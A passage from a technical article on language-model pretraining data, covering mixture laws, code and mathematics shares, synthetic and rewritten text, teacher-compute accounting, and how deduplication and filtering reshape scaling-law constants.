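| SlimPajama's own | 52 | 25 | 51 | 71 | 65 | 43 |
| Equal | 53 | 30 | 46 | 70 | 65 | 40 |
| Lowest average loss | 56 | 32 | 60 | 72 | 65 | 40 |
| Lowest OpenHermes loss | 58 | 37 | 67 | 72 | 65 | 40 |

(BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, HellaSwag asks which sentence continues one, and ARC-Challenge contains harder school science questions.)

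The OpenHermes shares raised MMLU from the level of guessing to 37%, did not change WinoGrande and lowered ARC-Challenge by three points. Each mixture had only one run, so the ARC-Challenge drop could be noise, but the MMLU gain is too large to be noise. This mixture therefore has a multiplier well above 1 on MMLU and about 1 on WinoGrande. The team had cut Common Crawl from 52% of the tokens to 37% and raised Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, from 3% to 13.5%, so part of the MMLU gain may come from familiarity with the format, as with MixtureVitae.

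### Predicting loss from the shares

A mixture law is a formula that predicts the loss on a given kind of text from the shares of the sources. The best-known one comes from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*. For a fixed model size and number of tokens, the loss on text of kind i is

L_i = c_i + k_i · exp(t_i1 · r_1 + t_i2 · r_2 + … + t_iM · r_M)

The r's are the shares of the M sources, which add up to 1. The constant c_i is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k_i scales the rest. More of source j lowers the loss on text i if t_ij is negative and raises it if t_ij is positive.

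The team first trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of GitHub code and web pages (about 1.3 to 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP). After they subtracted c_i from the loss, the logarithm of the remainder fell linearly as the share of the matching source rose. They then added books as a third source, fitted the law to 24 mixtures and predicted the losses of 8 others. The average error was 0.037 on code and less than 0.008 on books and on web pages. Always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses would have given errors of 0.88 on code, 0.13 on books and 0.10 on web pages, so the mixture mattered far more for code. In a later fit with five sources, most kinds of text had little effect on one another, but dialogue helped with internet text, and a group that included code and mathematics made prose harder to predict.

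Ye and colleagues then used the law to choose a mixture for a model with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens (6 × 10^20 FLOP). After 73% of its training steps, this model matched the final loss of a model trained on the default mixture, a multiplier of 1.37. The default mixture would have needed 48% more steps to match the new model's final loss, a multiplier of 1.48, but this figure is extrapolated beyond the end of the default run.

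Shukor and colleagues put model size and tokens into the same formula as the shares:

L = E + 1/(w_1 · h_1^g_1 + … + w_k · h_k^g_k) + A_h/N^α + B_h/D^β

Here h_1 to h_k are the shares of k sources, and the w's and g's are fitted separately for each test text. In the simpler, additive version of the law, A_h and B_h are constants. In the joint version, they also depend on the mixture, with A_h = (u_1 · h_1 + … + u_k · h_k)^p and a formula of the same form for B_h. With seven sources, the additive law has 19 constants to fit and the joint law has 33.

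The team fitted both laws to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using 20 to 60 mixtures at each size. These small runs took 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP altogether, about four times as much as one of the 7-billion-parameter models. The team then used the laws to predict the losses of 3-billion-parameter models trained on up to 100 billion tokens (1.8 × 10^21 FLOP), with mixtures not used in the fit. The average error was 1.39% for the additive law and 1.30% for the joint law, but errors varied a lot by source. The additive law's error was 0.31% on C4 but 4.45% on Wikipedia. The joint law cut the Wikipedia error to 2.09% but raised the error on GitHub code from 1.17% to 2.51%.

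With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a 1.3% error corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in compute at 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Comparisons between mixtures are less affected if the law errs in the same direction on all of them.

### An example with three sources

Suppose a developer trains on 80% web pages, 10% code and 10% mathematics, and considers moving ten percentage points from web pages to code. The table uses Ye and colleagues' formula with invented coefficients and k_i = 1 throughout. The conversion from changes in loss to multipliers assumes, as the additive law does, that changing the mixture shifts the loss by the same amount at every scale. The rest of the curve uses Hoffmann and colleagues' constants.

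| Test text | Exponent in the law | Change in loss | Multiplier at 10^21 FLOP | At 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | −0.5 × web share | +0.034 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Code | −1.5 × code share | −0.120 | 3.9 | 23 |
| Mathematics | −0.5 × code share − 2 × mathematics share | −0.038 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

For code, the exponential term falls from exp(−0.15) = 0.861 to exp(−0.30) = 0.741. Mathematics improves although its share stays the same, because some code helps with it in this example. Web text gets worse. A single multiplier for the new mixture would be an average of 0.7, 3.9 and 1.5, so it would depend on the weight given to each kind of text.

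The gap between the multipliers also widens as compute grows, because the mixture changes only the floor of the loss in the additive law, and the first section showed that a lower floor gives a growing multiplier. The multiplier of 23 shouldn't be taken literally, since it depends on the shift staying at exactly 0.120 over a hundredfold increase in compute. The joint law relaxes this assumption by also letting the mixture change the terms that shrink with scale. Shukor and colleagues tried letting the mixture change the exponents too, but this brought no consistent improvement.

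### How far to trust a mixture law

The additive law also implies that the best mixture is the same at every scale. As the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) points out, this amounts to assuming that small and large models rank mixtures in the same order. When Ye and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 20 mixtures, the rankings were broadly similar, but the largest set of mixtures that kept the same order at every size contained only 10. The order of closely ranked mixtures can therefore change with scale, as the order of whole corpora does.

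More recent laws are meant to account for this. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) includes model size in its law and tests the resulting mixtures on models of up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token. These mixtures gave higher benchmark accuracy than those from the baseline methods. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares the mixtures that several laws recommend by training new models on them. Its own law gave better predictions of held-out text than the exponential and additive laws in all four settings.

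Researchers who propose a new method usually choose what to compare it with, so an independent test is stronger evidence. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Aioli* that no existing method consistently beat simple stratified sampling, which draws from the sources in proportions fixed in advance. They attribute this to inaccurate estimates of the constants in the methods' mixture laws. Their own method estimates the constants and adjusts the shares during training.

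Developers use such methods in real runs. *Olmix* (Chen, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixing framework validated at scale for Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. But a mixture law predicts loss, and only experiments that measure reasoning or knowledge directly can show how a change in loss affects them.

### Adding code

Many developers believe that training on code improves reasoning in general. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each (5.6 × 10^20 FLOP), varying the share of code from 0% to 100%, with text making up the rest. The models were scored on 11 benchmarks of natural-language reasoning, two sets of trivia-style questions for world knowledge, and two sets of short Python tasks for coding. The table gives changes relative to the model trained without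 code, except for coding, because that model scored zero there.

| Share of code | Reasoning | World knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% | Reference score |
| 75% | Gain roughly maintained | −31% | – |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% | 2.6 times the reference |

Making code a quarter of the training data therefore helped reasoning slightly, hurt knowledge slightly and made coding possible. Adding more code kept improving coding but greatly reduced knowledge, because it replaced the text that contained the facts. An average over the three abilities would depend mainly on how many coding tasks it included.

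The loss of knowledge is partly a result of the experiment's design. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) distinguishes a competitive design, in which code replaces text, from an additive one, in which code is added to a fixed amount of text, which takes more compute. The competitive design is the relevant one for someone who knows only a run's total compute, because when total compute is fixed, every token of code replaces something else.

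A much larger study casts doubt on the benefit for reasoning. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and trained mixture-of-experts models of several sizes on it. They removed the code, increased the other sources proportionally to keep the token count the same, and trained again. Including code greatly improved programming but lowered mathematical benchmark scores by 14.38% overall. The harm was largest on hard problems and fairly small on GSM8K. Code also lowered scores on PIQA and HellaSwag.

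The two studies disagree partly because they define code differently. Zhao and colleagues counted only standalone programs, with explanations and comments removed. They put pages that mix code with explanation, such as worked solutions to problems in finance or science, in a separate category that stayed in the corpus throughout. Aryabumi and colleagues had removed GitHub and Stack Exchange from their text, so their model without code also missed much of this mixed material. The studies also used different benchmarks, and Aryabumi and colleagues did not include hard mathematics among their reasoning tasks. The newer result therefore doesn't show that the earlier gain was an error, but it suggests that explanations combined with code or mathematics help reasoning more than standalone programs do. A "share of code" that counts both together would hide this difference.

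Zhao and colleagues also removed mathematics in the same way. Including it raised scores on competitive programming by up to 37.11% but lowered scores on reasoning about code by up to 17.30%. In another experiment, they kept the number and share of mathematics tokens fixed and increased the proportion of highly structured examples with several steps of reasoning. Scores on difficult mathematics rose substantially, while coding scores fell by only about 1%.

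Training on a kind of material does not always measurably improve performance, even on matching tasks. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied only 30% of the training mixture, and training text of the same kind as the task had a detectable effect on 14 of its 27 tasks.

Trade-offs between abilities can also change with model size. *The Magic Correlations* trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and curated sources. At 240 million parameters (about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP), mixtures that improved one benchmark often hurt others in the same category, but at a billion parameters (3 × 10^20 FLOP), benchmarks in the same category tended to improve together. Aryabumi and colleagues instead found that the conflict between code and ordinary language grew with model size. A model trained first on code and then mostly on text scored 35% lower on coding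 than one trained on half code throughout, and the gap widened to 43% at 2.8 billion parameters.

### A large shift toward mathematics

Varying the shares in these experiments changes scores modestly, except in coding. A historical comparison of two developers' models on MATH, a set of competition problems, shows a much larger effect, but it is not a controlled experiment because the models differ in far more than their data.

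In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) started from PaLM, a general Google model with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. They trained it on another 26 billion tokens, mostly scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The result, Minerva 540B, solved about 34% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached about 36% with only 7 billion parameters. They started from a coding model already trained on about 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 500 billion, more than half of them from mathematical web pages.

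The compute totals are

Minerva 540B: 6 × 540 billion × 806 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeekMath 7B: 6 × 7 billion × 4.5 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP

DeepSeekMath therefore matched Minerva with about 14 times less compute, including the training that produced its starting model. Its last 500 billion tokens alone took 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 120 times less than Minerva's total.

The factor of 14 cannot be due to data alone, because Minerva was trained on only 1.5 tokens per parameter, far from the best split of compute between model size and training tokens. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues suggests that a better split could have reached the same loss with 3.6 times less compute, compared with 1.4 times less for DeepSeekMath. This difference accounts for a factor of about 2.5, which leaves a factor of between 5 and 6 for the combined effect of data, architecture and two years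 of improved training methods. The estimate is rough, since the formula describes loss on general text. The remaining factor also applies only to MATH and is no basis for predicting a model's knowledge of history.

### Changing the mixture late in training

Both models got most of their mathematics at the end. Developers now plan a mid-training stage for this and test its sources separately. For Beam, Reflection AI trained smaller models on mixtures with half the tokens from the previous stable mixture and half from the source under test. Using this much of one source makes it easier to see whether it helps one ability or harms another, but is less useful for predicting how much it will contribute to the final mixture, where its share may be far smaller.

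The mid-training mixture in *Olmo 3* (2025) has 100 billion tokens from many sources. A collection of general reasoning examples supplies 1.87% of them, and one synthetic mathematics set supplies 0.9%. The team ran quick, small tests of individual sources, then tested whole candidate mixtures, including the results after fine-tuning. Testing the whole mixture matters because the gains from separate sources may not add up.

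The earlier OLMo 2 models used mid-training mixtures of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), keeping each source's share roughly constant helped, so the team repeated the mathematics twice in the second mixture and four times in the third. Mathematics still fell from 20.8% of the mixture to 17.5% and then 10.8% (composition reproduced in *OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The team also averaged the parameters of several models that had seen the data in different orders. A comparison of scores before and after mid-training would therefore include the effects of averaging and the falling learning rate, as well as the effect of the data.

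Aryabumi and colleagues separated the effect of the data from that of the learning rate by running the last phase of training twice, with and without code, and lowering the learning rate in the same way both times. They trained a 470-million-parameter model on 40 billion more tokens of selected text, a tenth of its earlier token budget. The whole run took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Without code, this phase improved world knowledge by 3.1% and did not improve reasoning or coding. With 20% code, it improved reasoning by 3.6%, knowledge by 10.1% and coding by 20%. The code in this phase amounted to 8 billion tokens, less than 2% of the tokens in the whole run. These results come from single runs of a small model.

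Such text can also help early in pretraining. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) adds reasoning examples from the start of a pretraining run of a trillion tokens and reports gains of 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in code over a baseline without them. At this stage, a large and varied collection helped more than a smaller one of higher quality.

Two runs with nearly the same shares overall can produce different models. In the experiments of Aryabumi and colleagues, one model trained on 400 billion tokens that were half code throughout. Another trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion that were 90% text, which makes 55% code overall. The first model was 54.5% better at coding but worse at reasoning. An important source can also look negligible when its share is averaged over a whole run. OLMo 2 7B trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens, ending with a mid-training mixture that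 included 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics. Those tokens were a fifth of the mixture but less than 0.3% of the whole run.

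## Experiments with synthetic and rewritten text

Synthetic text adds to the existing training text, whereas changing the mixture only changes the proportions of what is already there. Researchers often call the model that writes synthetic text the teacher and the model that trains on it the student. The Nemotron-CC runs changed both the filtering and the synthetic text, but other experiments change only the synthetic text.

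### How developers make synthetic text

Rewriting takes its facts from an existing page, so the model doing it mainly has to write well. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) used Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to paraphrase passages from C4 in the style of Wikipedia or turn them into questions and answers. They limited passages to 300 tokens because the model often lost information from longer ones. They then mixed the paraphrases with the original text in equal amounts.

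A developer can generate text without a source page by asking a teacher model for a textbook chapter, a story or a set of exercises on a chosen topic. The facts in the text, and any errors or gaps, come from the teacher's parameters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) drew keywords at random from Common Crawl and asked Mistral-7B for chapters of about 450 tokens with definitions, examples and exercises. They varied the intended audience to make the chapters more diverse.

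Distillation is meant to pass a teacher model's abilities on to a student model. In its original form, the student is trained to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that follows in the text. A developer who has only the teacher's text can instead collect its answers to many questions and train the student on those. In practice, distillation overlaps with generating and paraphrasing text. Training on a generated textbook also passes on what the teacher learned about the subject, and so does training on a paraphrase if the teacher corrected the original page or added to it.

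Synthetic and rewritten text might teach more per token for several reasons. A paraphrase can drop a page's menus, repetition and clumsy sentences while keeping its facts. Questions and answers present facts in the format used in benchmarks and users' questions, and a worked solution spells out steps missing from the original page. If the teacher model also adds facts, the student model benefits from the teacher's training data.

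### Rewritten web pages

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each, using 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP per model. On eight benchmarks of general understanding, the model trained on C4 and paraphrases averaged 49.4%, compared with 47.3% for C4 alone. They estimated that paraphrasing made training about three times faster. But almost nine tenths of the gain in the average came from two benchmarks, BoolQ and TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and Maini and colleagues suspect that the paraphrasing model corrected misconceptions in the text, in which case part of the gain came from distillation.

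C4 is also an easy corpus to improve on. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) applied the Wikipedia-style paraphrasing to web text and kept only the originals and paraphrases that passed the DCLM classifier. Paraphrasing then did not help. With 1.4 billion parameters and 28.8 billion tokens (2.4 × 10^20 FLOP), the core score was 28.3 with paraphrases and 28.6 without. With 2.8 billion parameters and 55.9 billion tokens (9.4 × 10^20 FLOP), it was 34.0 with paraphrases and 35.4 without.

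More thorough rewriting produces better training data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each (1.5 × 10^20 FLOP). Half of each synthetic mixture was FineWeb-HQ, the pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rates highest, and the other half was rewritten versions of such pages. The same billion-parameter model did all the rewriting, and only its instructions changed.

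| Training text | Average over 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ alone | 11.82 |
| DCLM alone | 13.77 |
| FineWeb-HQ and summaries | 13.01 |
| FineWeb-HQ and Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| FineWeb-HQ and lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| FineWeb-HQ and tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| FineWeb-HQ and mathematics problems with solutions | 15.31 |

Training on paraphrases gave higher scores than training on the original pages, but lower scores than training on DCLM. Training on the mathematics problems gave scores 1.5 points higher than DCLM. This lead is probably real, because scores varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points between seeds in a separate set of repeated runs.

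It's less clear that the lead reflects a general improvement in the model. The 12 benchmarks include grade-school mathematics and questions about tables, which match the formats that did best. Tables written by a different teacher model raised the score on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, by 18.7 points over DCLM, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the average. On HellaSwag, the score fell from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues say that readers should separate the general quality of training text from its resemblance to the tests.

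### How much of the corpus to synthesize

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and the largest runs took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. They compared mixtures of synthetic text and unfiltered Common Crawl by measuring the models' loss on varied English text that included no code or mathematics.

| Training text | Compared with Common Crawl alone |
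|---|---|
| Paraphrases only | No faster |
| One third paraphrases | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger token budgets |
| Two thirds paraphrases | Similar to one third |
| Textbooks only | Clearly higher loss |
| One third textbooks | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks | Higher loss |

Mixing probably helps because synthetic text is too uniform on its own. The test text contained words and symbols that were rare in some of the training corpora, and these raised the loss. Coverage can't fully explain the results, because Common Crawl had the widest vocabulary and matched the test text most closely but did not give the lowest loss.

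The factor of 5 to 10 is not a good estimate of the multiplier over a modern corpus, because unfiltered Common Crawl is a weak baseline and the gain appears when small models train on many tokens. A billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens has seen far more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. A developer with only plain web text could therefore match the mixture with less compute by using a larger model than by training the small one for longer. When Kang and colleagues varied the model size at 50 billion tokens, the advantage of making textbooks one third of the data shrank as the models grew.

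In a finer search, Kang and colleagues found that the best share of paraphrases was about 30%, although they tested no mixture between 20% and 50%. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60% to 80% synthetic text. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict varied human text, which favors keeping a lot of it in the corpus, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which resemble their synthetic formats. Even in the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, student models trained only on synthetic text did worse than those trained on a mixture, mainly on everyday common sense. Models scored 12.32 when trained on tutorials alone and 14.30 when trained on tutorials mixed with web pages.

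### Textbooks and the Phi models

The best-known claim for generated text concerns Microsoft's early Phi models, from 2023. Microsoft trained these small models on textbook-like material written by GPT-3.5, sometimes together with web text. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with under 2 billion parameters outperformed models up to ten times larger while using a fraction of the training compute. Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites the Phi series as an example of synthetic data going further than ordinary distillation.

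The main objection to the Phi results is that a developer who chooses the topics of synthetic text can, deliberately or not, choose the ones that benchmarks test. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the benefit came from the quality of the text or the choice of topics, and complained that the generation process was largely opaque. If the choice of topics explains the scores, a Phi model would match larger models on the benchmarks but fall behind them on other tasks.

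One reply is that rewriting web pages keeps their topics and still helps. Niklaus and colleagues checked for leaked test questions and found matches in 735 documents per billion tokens of rewritten text, compared with 841 in the source pages. Their check matches strings, so it can miss reworded questions, and it does not measure whether the rewritten text resembles the tests in format.

*BeyondWeb* tests the effect of conversational format by training billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens (1.2 × 10^20 FLOP) and raising the share of naturally conversational pages, such as question-and-answer forums, from under 4% to 50%. Average accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, whereas training on the paper's synthetic text raised it by 4.9 points over filtered web text at the same compute. Familiarity with conversation therefore seems to explain little of the gain from synthetic text, though synthetic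 questions may resemble the benchmarks more closely than forum pages do.

The best evidence that rewriting does more than imitate tests comes from *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), which measured loss on ordinary web pages. The researchers trained 300-million-parameter models on only 200 million tokens of DCLM text, with as many epochs as helped. Adding 32 Wikipedia-style paraphrases of each document lowered the loss on held-out web pages from 3.55 to 3.41. They estimate that a model without paraphrases would have needed 1.48 times as much real text to reach the same loss. Splitting each document and inserting explanations that lead from one part to the next raised the factor to 1.80. These multipliers are on data, and apply to a developer who has run out of text but has plenty of compute.

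None of this directly supports training on generated textbooks, and open experiments with them have been disappointing. Cosmopedia, a public corpus of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories, scored 10.33 on the benchmarks of Niklaus and colleagues, below FineWeb-HQ. In *BeyondWeb*, replacing 40% of a lightly filtered web corpus with Cosmopedia raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average from 56.6% to 58.6%. Generated textbooks therefore look more useful as a supplement to web text than as a replacement. These results don't refute the Phi developers' claim, because they used a stronger teacher model and their own prompts. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of Phi-4 argue that the approach mostly helps reasoning in large runs, where more web text adds little. The Phi-4 developers also acknowledge that the approach provides limited factual grounding and risks more invented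 facts.

### A vendor's speed-up figures

DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the result, claims the largest speed-up from synthetic text at this scale for its *BeyondWeb* corpus. It trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each (8.6 × 10^21 FLOP). In the mixtures that included synthetic text, 40% of the tokens were synthetic. The company says the model trained on BeyondWeb needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the final accuracy of the one trained on RedPajama, and 66.2 billion to match the one trained on Nemotron-CC's high-quality synthetic text, which are speed-ups of 7.7 and 2.7 times.

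The factor of 7.7 is especially hard to interpret because RedPajama is lightly filtered, whereas DatologyAI rewrote pages from a selected part of DCLM, so the comparison includes the benefit of choosing better pages. The factor of 2.7 is more relevant to developers who already use good synthetic text. Both factors are based only on the tokens the student trains on and exclude the compute the teacher used to write them.

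### Counting the teacher's compute

Writing a token takes only the prediction step, about two of the six operations per active parameter that training needs. A teacher with N active parameters that writes T tokens therefore uses about

C_teacher ≈ 2NT

Training a student model with n parameters once on T tokens of synthetic text takes 6nT FLOPs. Generating the text takes more compute than this if the teacher model has more than three times as many active parameters as the student.

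Suppose a teacher model with 30 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens. This takes 2 × 30 billion × 1 trillion, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on those tokens takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer who declares only the student's training compute reports less than half of the total.

If synthetic text makes up a share s of the student's training tokens, the total compute is the student's own compute times

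1 + sN/(3n)

This is also the compute multiplier that the synthetic text must achieve before it saves any compute.

| Teacher's active parameters | Student's parameters | Synthetic share | Multiplier needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 8 billion | One half | 1.04 |
| 30 billion | 8 billion | One third | 1.42 |
| 30 billion | 8 billion | All | 2.25 |
| 70 billion | 8 billion | One half | 2.46 |
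| 30 billion | 100 billion | All | 1.10 |

The formula assumes that the student trains on each token once and that the developer keeps everything the teacher generates. Repeating the text, or training several students on it, spreads the generation compute over more training tokens. Discarding text raises the compute per token kept, and processing the source pages adds about 2N operations per token. Kim and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter teacher to generate about 3.7 billion tokens of paraphrases. This took roughly 6 × 10^19 FLOP, about 165 times the compute needed to train their small student for one pass over the real text.

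Generating synthetic text can take more chip time than its operation count suggests, because a teacher writes one token at a time and leaves much of the chip idle. By the formula, writing the 85 billion tokens of paraphrases in *Rephrasing the Web* took 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, half as much as training the student. Maini and colleagues put the writing at about 25,000 GPU-hours and the training at about 6,000, although their reported training speed implies nearly 11,000 for the training. Developers who use small teachers have since needed less chip time per token. Niklaus and colleagues generated 486 billion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher in about 14,700 GPU-hours on newer chips. An earlier corpus of 400 billion tokens, REWIRE, took about 352,000 GPU-hours with a 70-billion-parameter teacher.

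Training the teacher also takes compute. If the 30-billion-parameter teacher had itself trained on 10 trillion tokens, that would add 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 37 times the student's training compute. The full multiplier, which leaves this out, is the right one for judging what the student can do, regardless of who trained the teacher. But an estimate of what a developer could build from scratch has to include the teacher, since part of the apparent gain from data then comes from compute used to train another model. A developer who downloads an open model doesn't have to supply that compute.

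### When the teacher adds little

In most of these experiments, larger teachers produce better corpora only up to a modest size, which suggests that the gain does not come mostly from the teacher's knowledge. Niklaus and colleagues used 7.8 × 10^20 FLOP to train a 6.2-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems written by teachers of several sizes. The student scored 14.4 with a 270-million-parameter teacher, 16.9 with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and 16.7 with a 27-billion-parameter teacher. The 1-billion-parameter teacher was about a sixth of the student's size, and generating its problems took less than 3% as much compute as training the student.

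Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter teacher gave better results than a 3-billion one, but that 70 billion parameters brought no further gain. Their students had a billion parameters and trained on 5 billion tokens (3 × 10^19 FLOP). In *BeyondWeb*, the best of four teachers with 7 to 14 billion parameters had the lowest benchmark scores of the four. *BeyondWeb* also reports that training on plain summaries of web pages gave 46.7% accuracy, close to the 47.1% from Cosmopedia, which used a much larger teacher, so most of Cosmopedia's benefit may come from condensing information.

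Variety in a teacher's output may matter more than the teacher's ability. Niklaus and colleagues compared two 1.7-billion-parameter teachers, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. In a sample of mathematics problems, Qwen 3 always included a complete solution, while SmolLM2 did so only 68% of the time. Yet students trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.6, compared with 14.5 for those trained on Qwen 3's. More than three quarters of Qwen 3's outputs began with the same word, while SmolLM2's varied far more. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it on rewriting tasks, so variety may not be the only cause of the difference in scores.

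In *RePro*, rewriting web pages helped more than training longer on the originals, even though the teacher mostly preserved each page. Yu and Xiong used reinforcement learning to train this billion-parameter teacher, rewarding it for higher-quality text that kept the original's meaning, structure and approximate length. The 1.4-billion-parameter student scored 29.7 with the rewritten text and 28.6 without it. They also trained a model on four times as many tokens of unrewritten web text, to match the compute used for rewriting, and it scored only 27.9. This comparison is too favorable to rewriting, because they filled the larger budget with lower-quality pages. But with 2.8 billion parameters, training 50% longer on the same filtered pages added only 0.2 points, while the rewritten text added 1.3 without the longer training.

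Small teachers have usually trained on trillions of tokens themselves, so even these results don't rule out some distillation. Distillation is most visible on factual questions. In *RePro*, the 1.4-billion-parameter student scored 31.2 on world knowledge when trained on text from REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter teacher, compared with 29.8 with the faithful small teacher's text and 28.7 with plain web text. The larger teacher's text still led to a lower overall score than the small teacher's. Yu and Xiong attribute the knowledge advantage to facts that the larger teacher added while rewriting.

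## Whether the gain survives at larger compute

Of the experiments described so far that changed only the corpus, the largest used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten thousand times more. An outsider who wants to correct a prediction for such a model has to extrapolate a multiplier from the smaller experiments.

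The multiplier can change as compute grows because the better corpus has a scaling curve of a different shape. It can also change because good text is scarce. Training a large model can use up a strictly filtered corpus that would be more than enough for a small one, and the developer then has to repeat the text or accept worse pages.

### How filtering changes the constants

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied the shape of scaling curves directly. They built QualityPajama, a set of 23 corpora derived from Common Crawl. Fourteen came from filtering and deduplication, and nine contain text that Mistral-7B rewrote. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, without repeating any document within a training run, and fitted the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β separately for each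 corpus.

If better data only made each token count for more, or shrank both shortfalls by the same proportion, the exponents would not change and the multiplier would be the same at every level of compute. In these fits, all five constants changed, including the exponents. The table shows the effect of removing exact duplicates from a corpus that had already been through several filters.

| Corpus | A | α | B | β | E |
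|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With duplicates | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.171 | 0.50 |
| Without exact duplicates | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.156 | 0.05 |

The smaller A and B lower the loss, but the smaller exponents make it fall more slowly as the model and the corpus grow. Ardalani and colleagues found that, across the filtered corpora, a corpus with a better exponent usually had a worse coefficient. The rank correlation was 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β.

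Some of that coupling between exponents and coefficients follows from algebra. The models have around 10^9 parameters, and at that size raising α from 0.34 to 0.39 makes N^α 2.8 times larger, so A must also be 2.8 times larger to give the same loss. A small error in a fitted exponent therefore produces a matching error in its coefficient, and the correlation alone can't show that better data has two opposing effects.

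The fitted curves often cross, so the corpus with the lowest loss at small scale may not have the lowest loss at larger scale. The ranking of corpora also depends on whether parameters, tokens or total compute is the limiting resource, and the best share of synthetic text shifts as compute grows. Some results do replicate across laboratories. For example, selecting pages with a high PageRank did no better than omitting that filter, as in DataComp-LM. Pages missing from the PageRank table did better, probably because they were more recent.

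The largest differences in the paper are in how a developer should divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens. At the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the fitted optimal model size differs between corpora by a factor of up to 14, and the optimal token count by a factor of up to 13. The optimal number of tokens per parameter therefore differs by a factor of up to 182.

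That figure is an extrapolation. The largest run on filtered corpora used 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, or about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 used 20,000 times more. The best ratio grows with compute C as C^0.05 on one corpus and as C^0.40 on another, so the gap between these two widens by a factor of 34 from the largest run to Llama's compute. If they are also the two extremes, as their exponents suggest, the gap at the largest run was only about fivefold. Even a fivefold gap is hard to reconcile with the results in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, where the best ratio hardly changed between filters at up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

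### The hundredfold gain from deduplication

Ardalani and colleagues also report that exact deduplication, which kept 83% of the text, made training 100 times more compute-efficient. If this were right, deduplication would help far more than any of the filters in the controlled experiments.

The paper doesn't state the compute at which this holds, and it is inconsistent with the paper's own ratios. According to the paper, deduplication with a looser definition of a duplicate, which also removes near-copies, needs 300 times less compute than no deduplication and 10 times less than exact deduplication. That would imply that exact deduplication needs 30 times less compute than no deduplication.

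The table gives the multiplier that the published constants imply for exact deduplication when each corpus is trained at its own best split. The last column gives both corpora the same floor and keeps the other constants unchanged.

| Training compute | Multiplier with the fitted floors | Multiplier with equal floors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^21 FLOP (largest run) | 13 | 5 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 35 | 2 |
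| 10^27 FLOP | 120 | 1.4 |

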